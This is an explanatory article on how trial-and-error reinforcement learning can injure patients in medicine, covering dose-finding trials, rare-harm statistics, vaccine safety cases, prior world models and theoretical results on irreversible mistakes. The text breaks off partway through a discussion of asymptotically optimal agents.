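# Learning by trial and error where mistakes harm people, and how a prior world model can rule out dangerous actions

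## Background: trial-and-error learning, clinical trials and world models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer system learns which actions to take from the rewards and losses that follow them. It suits problems in which one decision affects the next, which are common in medicine. For example, a doctor adjusts a drug, watches the patient and adjusts again. But a system with no prior knowledge has to try actions to find out what they do, and in medicine some of those trials injure people, occasionally permanently. One proposed remedy is to give the system a predictive model of the patient, called a world model, before it acts, so that it can predict which actions would cause harm and avoid them.

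### Reinforcement learning

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, describes the set-up as a loop. An agent (the learner) observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

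$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation averages over everything chance might do along the way. If the agent can see the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

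Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the state is an imperfect record of a patient's condition, the actions are clinical choices, and the reward has to represent several outcomes at once. Choosing the reward is hard because deaths matter most but provide a sparse signal, while rewarding short hospital stays can teach a policy to send patients home too early. Zhao also advises against encoding a firm clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because an optimiser can still choose the prohibited action if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

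An agent that does not yet know the rewards can exploit, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, or explore, which means taking an action to learn its effects. In the textbook example, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with different payout rates and has to put coins into some bad ones to find the best. The simplest version of the problem, in which actions earn rewards but do not change the next state, is called a "bandit" after these machines. Murphy lists clinical trials among the applications, with the patient's features as the context and the choice of drug or placebo as the action. The gambler loses only coins by exploring, but exploration in a trial can injure a patient, and exploration that does so is called harmful exploration.

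### Learning by acting, from records and in simulation

Some medical systems learn by acting on real people. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a system deployed in a registered trial that sends people prompts to brush their teeth and learns the best times to send them. A badly timed prompt annoys its recipient only briefly, so exploration carried little risk.

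Where mistakes do more harm, researchers mostly turn to offline learning, in which the system learns a policy from existing data and takes no new actions. Zhao's reason is that unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. But offline learning is vulnerable to confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, making a treatment look better or worse in the records than it is. In intensive care, doctors treat the sickest patients differently from the rest, for reasons the records capture only in part, so a drug reserved for dying patients can look lethal. A policy learned offline may also favour rare actions, which have the least data to support them.

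In a simulation, a learner can try dangerous actions without harming anyone. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MedGym, a simulated setting for treatment policies in which disease progresses in continuous time and interventions come at irregular intervals. It also acknowledges that readers could mistake a good score for evidence of clinical effectiveness and use a policy too early. How far the results apply to real patients depends on how accurately the simulator models them.

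### Clinical trials and the five-dose example

Clinical trials are medicine's established way of learning by acting, and regulators divide them into phases so that few people are exposed when least is known about the drug. The US rules are in *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the eCFR, the online federal code. Phase 1 tests a new drug in humans for the first time, generally in 20 to 80 people, to learn how the body handles it and what side effects occur as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in people with the disease, and usually involves no more than several hundred. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand people to assess the drug's benefits against its risks. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3, so about six or seven in every hundred drugs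 that enter phase 1 get through all three.

Phase 1 matters most for exploration, because nobody has yet seen what the drug does to a person. Researchers do have animal data, which they use to help set doses. For cancer drugs, they recruit patients with the cancer the drug is meant to treat.

A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect serious enough to prevent an increase in dose (US National Cancer Institute [NCI] dictionary, *dose-limiting*). The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose that does not cause unacceptable side effects, and trials find it by giving increasing doses to different groups of people (NCI dictionary, *maximum tolerated dose*). *LORDs* (2025), a paper on trial design, states the assumption behind raising the dose, which is that a higher dose may work better if it is not prohibitively toxic.

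A trial has to define "unacceptable" toxicity with a number. *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026) gives 25% as an example target and defines the maximum tolerated dose as the one whose toxicity rate is closest to the target. This dose can be higher than the highest dose within a 25% limit. If two doses have toxicity rates of 15% and 30%, the closest-to-target rule picks the 30% dose, which the limit would exclude. A limit is the stricter standard and the more natural one when the concern is safety.

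An invented trial makes this concrete. A new drug comes in five doses, with these true rates of severe (dose-limiting) toxicity:

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of severe toxicity | 2% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 70% |

The limit on the rate of severe toxicity is 25%. The learner does not know the rate for each dose. It chooses a dose for each patient and sees only whether that patient suffers severe toxicity. Dose 3 is the maximum tolerated dose under both definitions, but a learner that tries all five doses to find it will injure patients. The probability that three patients in a row avoid severe toxicity is 0.6³, or about 22%, at dose 4 and 0.85³, or about 61%, at dose 3, so three patients without severe toxicity are only weak evidence that a dose is within the limit.

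### What a world model is

A world model predicts what state follows from a given state and a given action. In symbols it is a probability distribution,

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

which gives the probability of each possible next state. Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, trace the idea to Dyna, Richard Sutton's early reinforcement-learning design, in which an agent learned both from real experience and from the output of a model it had built.

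Because the action is an input, a user can hold the patient fixed and compare treatments. And because the output is another state, the model can take its own prediction as the next starting point and look several steps ahead:

$$p(s_2\mid s_0,a_0,a_1)=\sum_{s_1}p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)$$

Researchers call this a rollout. Errors roll forward along with everything else. For safety the useful quantity is simpler. If $H$ is the set of states that count as harm, then

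$$P(\text{harm}\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in H}p(s'\mid s,a)$$

is the predicted probability that the action injures the patient, and it is available before anyone takes the action. In the five-dose trial the whole model shrinks to five such numbers. A learner with a correct model would read 0.40 against dose 4 and know, without treating a single patient, that the dose breaks the limit.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways to use a world model. A system can plan by comparing candidate actions in the model just before it acts. It can also learn a policy from imagined experience, though the policy may keep the model's biases long after it stops using the model. Or people can use the model only to test and rank policies that came from elsewhere.

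World models are easily confused with policies, risk scores and digital twins. A policy maps a state to an action ("give dose 3") but doesn't predict what dose 5 would have done. A risk score estimates the chance of an outcome by some date, such as death within 30 days. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Medical world models in healthcare* that such scores rarely let the action vary and do not simulate how the patient's state changes step by step. A digital twin represents one particular patient and is updated with that patient's new measurements. It may use a world model to make its predictions, but a world model can also describe patients in general. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a world model. They add that including the treatment as an input does not make a prediction causal. A model fitted to confounded records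 will give confounded answers to "what if" questions.

### Chance and model uncertainty

A prediction of harm can be uncertain because the world is random or because the learner is ignorant. Even if the learner knew that dose 4 causes severe toxicity in exactly 40% of patients, it could not tell whether the next patient would be one of them. This uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric uncertainty. Before the trial, the learner also does not know whether the rate is 4% or 40%. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and learning the rate would remove it.

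A standard calculation, which Murphy uses for bandit problems, shows model uncertainty shrinking. The learner describes its beliefs about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. After $h$ patients with severe toxicity and $u$ without, the new belief is

$$\text{Beta}(a+h,\;b+u)$$

A Beta(1, 1) prior makes every harm rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the probability that a dose's harm rate exceeds the 25% limit is 75%. After three patients take the dose unharmed, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 4). Its mean is 20%, below the limit, but the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is still 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

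Where the line falls between the two kinds of doubt depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can explain what a simpler one has to treat as noise. If a gene determined which patients were harmed at dose 4, a model without the gene would give every patient a 40% chance of harm, while a model that included it could identify the patients who should not receive that dose.

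Model uncertainty is usually defined as doubt that shrinks with more data, but this definition doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this matters, using a world with two regions. All the data come from the first region, where outcomes are coin flips. In the second region, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, but a single observation in the second reveals it. An untried dose is in much the same position if nothing links the doses. Giving dose 1 to a thousand patients would not reduce the doubt about dose 5. Resolving that doubt would require giving patients dose 5, which is the risk the trial is meant to spare them. Young also shows that a popular measure of model uncertainty, the disagreement among several separately trained neural networks, can fall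 to zero while the real doubt persists.

Prior knowledge can let a learner rule out a dangerous dose before anyone takes it. If the learner can assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises, then evidence that dose 4 is too toxic is also evidence that dose 5 is too toxic.

### Where a prior model comes from

A world model is prior if the learner has it before it first acts in a given setting. The model may well be based on data, including data from other people's trial and error in animals or earlier patients, but the learner does not have to collect those data again on its own patients.

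The oldest source is physiology. Pharmacologists have equations for how a drug enters, spreads through and leaves the body. Fan and colleagues describe hybrid models that combine such equations with neural networks, as well as growth laws that forecast how tumours respond to treatment. The equations reduce the number of physiologically impossible predictions, but they also add assumptions that someone has to check.

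Dose-response curves are a less detailed kind of prior, and dose-finding trials already use them. *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* builds on a method in which statisticians guess the toxicity rate at each dose before the trial opens. This set of guesses is called a "skeleton". As results arrive, the statisticians adjust a single parameter that shifts the whole curve, so a result at one dose changes the estimates for all doses. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) adds pharmacology data to the curve.

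Expert rules can be even cruder. MYCIN, an early medical AI program, used hand-written if–then rules to recommend treatments for infections. Dose-finding trials also have rules, such as a ban on skipping untried doses. Such a rule works like a world model that makes a single prediction, "too dangerous", for a whole class of actions, without giving a probability.

Patient records offer far more detail. *EHRWorld* (2026) uses hospital records that run from admission to discharge to learn how patients' conditions change under treatment. Other record-based models are larger but further from the definition of a world model. Delphi-2M, which Fan and colleagues discuss, learned from the data of 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study and predicts rates for more than 1,000 diseases from a person's history. Such models generally represent a treatment as one more event in that history,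 so they forecast what tends to come next and are much less suited to comparing two drugs.

Pretrained language models are the newest candidate for a world model, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Future Querying*, Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026) gave models a patient's notes up to some moment and asked questions about what happened next. On real intensive-care notes, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 got more than half the answers right, and both did so narrowly. These scores are hard to interpret because a patient's future depends partly on chance and the study gives no score for human clinicians. The test also covers only forecasts under the care the patient actually received, while a world model must also predict what would happen under different care.

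Other researchers use a language model only to supply a prior distribution and do the rest of the analysis with ordinary statistics. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, did this for side-effect counts in a prostate cancer trial with 468 patients. They report that their best prior, with 80% of the training data, predicted at least as well as a standard prior with all of it. They also state that every language-model prior beat the standard one, but in their results only five of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and setting did, while one tied and six did worse. The best prior's advantage over the standard one was smaller than the variation between test runs.

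Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran a broader check on regression problems outside drug trials. The language model's guesses helped on six of 18 external problems and hurt on four. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, because repeated answers shared the same mistakes. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. The safest approach they found was a mixture that weights the prior based on the data, but there are no direct data for setting that weight for a dose that nobody has taken.

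## How the need for data becomes harm to people

The argument that trial-and-error learning injures patients has four premises:

1. Without prior knowledge, a learner can find out what an action does only by taking it.
2. Reliable learning takes many tries, and more of them when the harm is rare.
3. In medicine, every try falls on a person.
4. No other source supplies the data.

If all four premises are true and some actions are dangerous, a learner that starts with no knowledge will probably injure people before it finds a good policy. The condition about dangerous actions usually holds for new drugs and doses, but not for systems such as Oralytics, whose worst mistake is sending an unwelcome reminder to brush one's teeth. The premise about rare harms is mostly arithmetic. The premise that no other source exists is false if taken literally, and the case for prior world models depends on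 how much other sources can provide.

### Whether a learner has to try everything

In learning theory, the usual assumption is that a learner must try things to learn about them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms proven to perform well in the long run essentially try every possible behaviour. These proofs rely on the learner being able to make up for any mistake later, which it cannot do when harm is irreversible.

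Plaut and colleagues also offer the best objection to the premise. Before their learner acts, it can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in that situation. The learner also applies the lesson to similar situations, though less reliably the less similar they are. Doctors learn about poisons in much the same way, by being taught which substances are harmful. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even when some mistakes are permanent, the learner's average shortfall against the mentor shrinks towards zero and it asks for help less and less often.

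But a mentor can only pass on what somebody already knows. An experienced doctor can stop a system from giving a fatal dose of morphine. When a new drug enters its first human trial, nobody knows for certain whether dose 4 is safe.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the description of a patient gets longer. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the total shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The bound on the average shortfall per step therefore falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten measurements per patient, halving that bound takes $2^{22}$ (about four million) times as many steps. This is a worst-case figure, and real patients are probably more predictable, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on what counts as "similar".

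So the first premise should instead be that either somebody must have taken the action before, or the learner must know something that connects it to actions people have already taken. If neither is true, the learner has to try the action.

### How many patients it takes to rule out a harm

Suppose a drug injures a fraction $p$ of patients, each independently of the others. The probability that $n$ patients all escape injury is $(1-p)^n$. If $n$ patients have taken the drug and all of them escaped, how high could $p$ still be? Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

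$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a trial needs about 3,000 patients and no cases to exclude a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If one case appears, the trial needs about 4,700 patients for the same confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on how specialists assess drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a trial of 3,000 people includes 300 over the age of 80, it can therefore exclude only harms that affect at least 1 in 100 of that group.

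Regulators accept this limit. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline on drugs for long-term use in conditions that don't threaten life. It states that 100 patients treated for a year without a serious adverse event give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%. About 1,500 people are expected to be treated in total. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the rule of three excludes a rate above 1 in 500. Under the guideline, drug development is not expected to characterise harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

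The rule of three is also optimistic, because it assumes that the harm never occurs without the drug. When it does, researchers need a comparison group and many more people. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, is an example. US regulators licensed it in 1998, and within about a year surveillance linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) puts the risk at about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review, gives a range of one in 4,670 to one in 9,474, and adds that the trials before licensing had shown signs of the problem but were too small to demonstrate it.

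The drug company Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry the same risk. Its trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, half of them on placebo. Even so, the designers expected very few cases. Intussusception occurs naturally in about 50 of every 100,000 infants a year, and they planned on 102 days of observation per infant, so the first 60,000 infants would produce

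$$60{,}000\times\frac{50}{100{,}000}\times\frac{102}{365}\approx 8$$

cases if the vaccine was harmless. With so few, the trial could not measure the vaccine's effect precisely. Its final test was whether the 95% confidence interval excluded a more than tenfold increase in risk. RotaTeq passed. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review, later surveillance in some countries nevertheless found one or two additional cases per 100,000 infants, both for RotaTeq and for its competitor Rotarix. A trial of 70,000 infants could exclude a danger as large as RotaShield's and still miss one five to ten times smaller.

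### Common harms and the Lai–Robbins bound

Common harms show up after fewer tries, but they injure more people in the process. In the five-dose trial from the background section, the simplest plan is to give each dose to 20 patients. The expected number of severe toxicities is

$$20\times(0.02+0.05+0.15+0.40+0.70)=26.4$$

or about 26 in 100 patients, and 22 of them come from doses 4 and 5. Had all 100 patients taken dose 3, the expected number would be 15. Twenty patients per dose is not even enough to be sure of the answer. There is a 13% chance that five or fewer of the 20 patients on dose 4 suffer severe toxicity, in which case the dose appears to be within the 25% limit. There is a 7% chance that dose 3, which is within the limit, appears to exceed it. Real dose-finding trials avoid this plan and raise the dose in steps, under rules that a later section describes.

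A learner can also reduce the damage by moving patients towards the better treatments as results come in. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that there is a limit to what this can save. Their result covers bandit problems and applies to any learner that does well on every problem of the kind it might face, meaning that its total shortfall against the best action always grows more slowly than any power of the number of tries, $T$. If $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the learner takes an inferior action $a$, then

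$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{D(p_a\,\|\,p^*)}$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of the outcome under action $a$ and $p^*$ is its probability under the best action. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the results of two actions tell them apart. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

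The learner has to keep returning to the inferior action. In the long run, the number of returns grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries, and it is larger when the two actions are hard to tell apart. The minimum total loss is the sum, over all inferior actions, of the minimum number of times each is tried multiplied by how much worse it is than the best action.

Early results can mislead. A learner that permanently stopped using a drug after a few patients happened to do badly on it would never correct the mistake if that drug was in fact the best.

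If two equally effective drugs cause severe toxicity in 15% and 40% of patients, $D$ is about 0.18, and each doubling of the number of patients adds roughly four who must take the worse drug. If the rates are instead 1 and 2 in 1,000, $D$ is about 0.0004 and each doubling adds about 1,800. The bound describes the long run, so it doesn't give an exact count for a small trial. It also assumes that results for one drug carry no information about the other. A learner that knows toxicity rises with dose can do better.

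### Data needs in games and in trials

The amount of experience that learning systems need is best documented for video games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how Mnih and colleagues trained a system in 2013 to play Atari games directly from screen pixels. Their 2015 version beat human-level scores on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It needed about 38 days' worth of play for each game. Letting a system learn from that much trial and error on patients would be absurd, because its mistakes could harm them.

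Researchers have since greatly reduced the data required. A standard test, Atari 100k, allows a system 100,000 interactions per game, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts to 1.85 hours of play. That is about a five-hundredth of the 2015 figure. In mid-2025 the leading system on this test was EfficientZero V2, which searches ahead through possible moves before each action. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, reached 0.96 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Their system learned each of 26 games from scratch and had no world model to plan with. It averages the estimates of five neural networks. A single network scored 0.84 with about an eighth of the computing. The games do not require advanced exploration, so they are an easier case than an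 unknown drug.

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule of three to the study's medians.

| Type of medicine | Median number of people | Harm rate still possible if no case appeared |
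|---|---|---|
| Medicines for common diseases (non-orphan) | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| Medicines for rare diseases (orphan) | 333 | 1 in 110 |
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 |

These numbers are falling. The median across all medicines was about 1,900 in 2011 and has generally stayed below 900 since 2017.

One hundred thousand interactions is 56 times the median of 1,787 people, but one patient can supply many decisions. If doctors review an intensive-care patient's treatment every four hours, that patient supplies 56 decisions in a little over nine days. Counting only decisions, the best from-scratch learners need an amount of data no longer far from what a large trial could provide. But a game restarts after every loss, so a learner can spend much of its two hours losing and still finish with a good score, whereas a patient who dies on the second day supplies no more decisions.

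The largest improvement came in 2026, on a set of puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers checked that a million random steps would not beat any level after the introductory one. In one game, people took fewer than five actions on the first level and about 50 on the sixth. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline in a set-up that preserved its reasoning from turn to turn, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%.

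AI does not always need a great many tries to learn, since a system can now learn an unfamiliar game in dozens of actions. This matters less for medicine than it seems to, mainly because the games are deterministic. A move that loses the game once will lose it every time in the same position, so a single try is enough to learn its effect. But one patient taking dose 4 unharmed is almost no evidence that the dose is safe for others. The rule of three does not depend on the learner's intelligence, so even a brilliant learner needs three thousand patients unless it knows something that lets it predict who will be harmed.

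GPT-6 Astra also came to the games with what it had learned in training. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game as a compact symbolic world model and used that model to plan. Its efficiency is therefore better evidence that prior knowledge and modelling help than that a system without them would need little data.

A more efficient learner might still learn more from each patient. In the RotaShield trials, vaccinated infants had more vomiting, abdominal pain and bloody stools than unvaccinated infants. These can all be signs of intussusception. A learner would have to know how the bowel works to recognize this, but it might then have warned of the risk before there were enough confirmed cases to prove it.

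### Medicine already experiments on people

Clinical trials legally give people unproven treatments every day. A learning system that does the same differs from them in the conditions under which it operates.

Consent is the most familiar safeguard. Participants agree to take part after researchers explain the treatment, its known risks and what remains unknown, and they can leave when they like. Researchers must therefore be able to describe the experiment in advance. They can't do this if a learner is free to choose any action, because it hasn't yet chosen what to try on the fortieth patient.

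Equipoise, in the standard form that the philosopher Benjamin Freedman gave it in 1987, is honest disagreement among medical experts about which treatment is better. While experts disagree, a trial may assign patients to treatments at random, and a doctor who has a hunch about which is better may still enrol patients. The trial may not give any patients a treatment that the profession already knows is worse.

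Trial practice and bandit learning conflict over when to stop exploring. Under the Lai–Robbins bound, a learner guaranteed to do well on every problem must keep returning to the treatment that looks worse for as long as it treats patients, even long after the evidence has ended any honest disagreement. Researchers running a trial stop instead, accepting a small chance of having picked the wrong treatment, and later patients receive the one that did better. A learner can also stop exploring, but it then loses that guarantee. Equipoise fits first-in-human dose-finding less well, because there is often no rival treatment to compare. Participants there depend more on consent and cautious dose increases for protection.

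The third protection is independent monitoring, in which a board of outside experts examines the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping the trial. In the RotaTeq trial, which Heyse and colleagues describe, staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and sites were to report any case of intussusception to Merck within 24 hours. The board compared the number of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups with limits fixed in advance. Six cases would have reached the 42-day limit if all six were in the vaccine group, which would happen by chance once in 64 times. In the designers' simulations, the trial stopped by accident 6% of the time when the vaccine was harmless. It stopped 85% or 91% of the time when the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, depending on which study of RotaShield the pattern came from.

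Such monitoring limits harm but cannot prevent it, because the board has no evidence to act on until infants fall ill. Monitoring also depends on waiting for results. Suppose severe toxicity in the five-dose trial takes six weeks to appear, and a learner treats one patient a day, spread evenly over the doses. The learner will treat 42 people before the first result arrives, and about 11 of them will suffer severe toxicity.

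An unconstrained learner lacks all three protections because it maximises expected total reward, which doesn't account for consent, honest disagreement among experts or an outside body with the power to stop it. Programmers can add some of these protections. *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* (Åslund and Lomuscio, 2024) turns trial rules into constraints on a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The rules specify how long to wait for side effects, how many people may be exposed to them and which groups, such as pregnant people, to leave out. Regulators in the model, who are separate from the learner, can label an outcome unsafe even if nobody listed it beforehand. The algorithm provably obeys the rules with high probability, but it learns more slowly early on. Åslund and Lomuscio tested it on simulated recommendation systems, so its performance in a real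 trial is unknown.

The fact that medicine already experiments on people therefore justifies trial and error only by learners that accept medicine's restrictions. Under those restrictions, a learner has to wait, start with three patients and stop at the first bad sign, so it gets far less data than one playing Atari and needs to know more before it begins.

### Other sources of data

Data can clearly come from sources other than new patients. Drug developers have animal studies, laboratory results and experience with related drugs. Hospitals have records of past treatment, though these suffer from confounding. It is much less clear whether such sources can replace new patients.

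Regulators often use earlier evidence about a drug to decide whether it needs more study. The European Medicines Agency's guideline lists animal results, the record of chemically related drugs and the way the body handles a drug as possible reasons to study more patients than usual, or for longer.

Merck was in a similar position after RotaShield was withdrawn. The company had reason to be optimistic about RotaTeq, since natural rotavirus infection did not appear to cause intussusception and preclinical data suggested that the two vaccines behaved differently. This evidence was enough to justify continuing, and it proved right on the main point. But it could not replace the trial with 70,000 infants, and it did not reveal the smaller risk that surveillance found later.

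Surveillance after approval supplies the large numbers of patients that trials lack. Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the medicines in their study entered the EU market with plans for additional safety monitoring. But each use that supplies data also exposes a person to possible harm, and that person usually never agreed to take part in an experiment.

Research on safe exploration relies on outside knowledge too. The method in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of policies already known to be safe and explores cautiously outwards. The paper suggests obtaining this first set from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations, and calls it "unrealistic" to expect safety without any prior knowledge.

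These other sources can also help a learner without proving that a dose is safe. Certifying that a dose harms fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 requires data from thousands of patients, which no animal study can replace, but it is much easier to recognise that a dose is likely to harm 40% or 70% of patients. In the five-dose trial, a source that could only identify doses 4 and 5 as too dangerous would prevent 22 of the 26 expected injuries.

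## Why a learner with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety

With enough data, a learner can find out how dangerous an action is, but it cannot undo the harm it causes while collecting the data. Irreversible harm is therefore a separate problem from the number of tries. If chance played no part in medicine and giving a treatment once revealed everything about it, one patient per treatment would be enough and the rule of three would no longer matter, but the learner could still kill that patient.

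### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues reduce the problem to a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, whatever the learner does afterwards. The learner has no information about which is which.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, works out the losses in an earlier version of the puzzle, which goes back to Marcus Hutter's work of 2005. The measure of loss is regret, the total reward a learner gives up compared with the best policy. If heaven pays 1 per step and hell pays 0, the regret over $T$ steps is:

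| | Learner takes action 1 | Learner takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A: action 1 leads to heaven | 0 | $T$ |
| World B: action 2 leads to heaven | $T$ | 0 |

Choosing at random doesn't help. A learner that takes action 1 with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $(1-q)T$ in world A and $qT$ in world B. These add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Theorists normally count a learner as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, but here the average stays at one half or more in at least one world, however long the learner runs. Lack of data isn't the cause, since the learner knows which world it is in after a single step.

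Hospitals usually have a third option, which is to keep giving the standard treatment. A learner that always does this can avoid hell, but it will never find heaven. It also relies on prior knowledge that the standard treatment is tolerable.

### What a 99% reliable prior changes

Now suppose the learner starts with a model that gives action 1 a 99% chance of leading to heaven. If the model is well calibrated, such predictions come true 99 times in 100, so taking action 1 reduces the learner's expected regret from $T/2$ to $T/100$.

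That is a fiftyfold improvement, but the worst case is unchanged. In world B, the learner confidently takes the wrong action and loses everything. A prior can make disaster unlikely, but it cannot guarantee safety unless it rules out one of the two worlds completely.

The improvement also depends on the 99% figure being accurate. Leike uses a similar example to show how much an agent's score can depend on the prior. Under a prior that gives 99.9% of its weight to world A, an agent that starts with action 1 scores more than 0.999 out of 1, and one that starts with action 2 less than 0.001. A prior that favours world B would reverse the scores. High confidence is not evidence of accuracy, so somebody has to check the model's predictions against real outcomes.

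Small risks also add up when one patient needs many decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, write $\mu_t$ for the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. The probability of avoiding it throughout is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

If each decision carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, an intensive-care patient who needs 56 decisions has only a 57% chance of getting through them all ($0.99^{56}$). To raise that to 99%, the risk per decision would have to fall to about 1 in 5,600.

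### Why the usual guarantees do not apply

Most proofs about reinforcement learning assume that Heaven or Hell cannot arise. Some commonly assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Others assume that the environment resets, as a video game does after a loss. Leike states a more general condition, called recoverability. Suppose a learner follows the worst possible policy for $t$ steps and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, its disadvantage compared with having followed the best policy all along shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. An environment where a mistake can permanently damage a patient's organs is not recoverable.

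Some theorists instead judge the learner only by how well it does from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, acknowledge the odd consequence that an agent counts as optimal once it has walked into an inescapable hell, because no other policy would do better there.

Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that learners that explore at random and have guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy considers this unacceptable in work such as surgery, unless the learner can make its mistakes in a sufficiently realistic simulation.

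A clinical trial resets, in a sense, with each new patient. If dose 4 injures one patient, the next arrives uninjured and the learner can continue. A bandit algorithm's assumptions can therefore hold for the trial as a whole even though the injured patient never recovers. In the mathematics, the injury is a fixed loss that good results in later patients can outweigh, so a proof that the learner recovers from its mistakes does not show that injured patients will recover.

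### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Could a learner be safe if it only had to do well eventually? Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest aim leads to trouble. They consider learners that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

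in every computable environment $\nu$, which is any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward the learner can expect, scaled from 0 to 1 and with distant rewards counting less, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. This is the strong version of the definition. In the weak version only the average gap has to shrink to zero. Both versions ignore past mistakes, since they compare the learner with the best policy from wherever it now stands.

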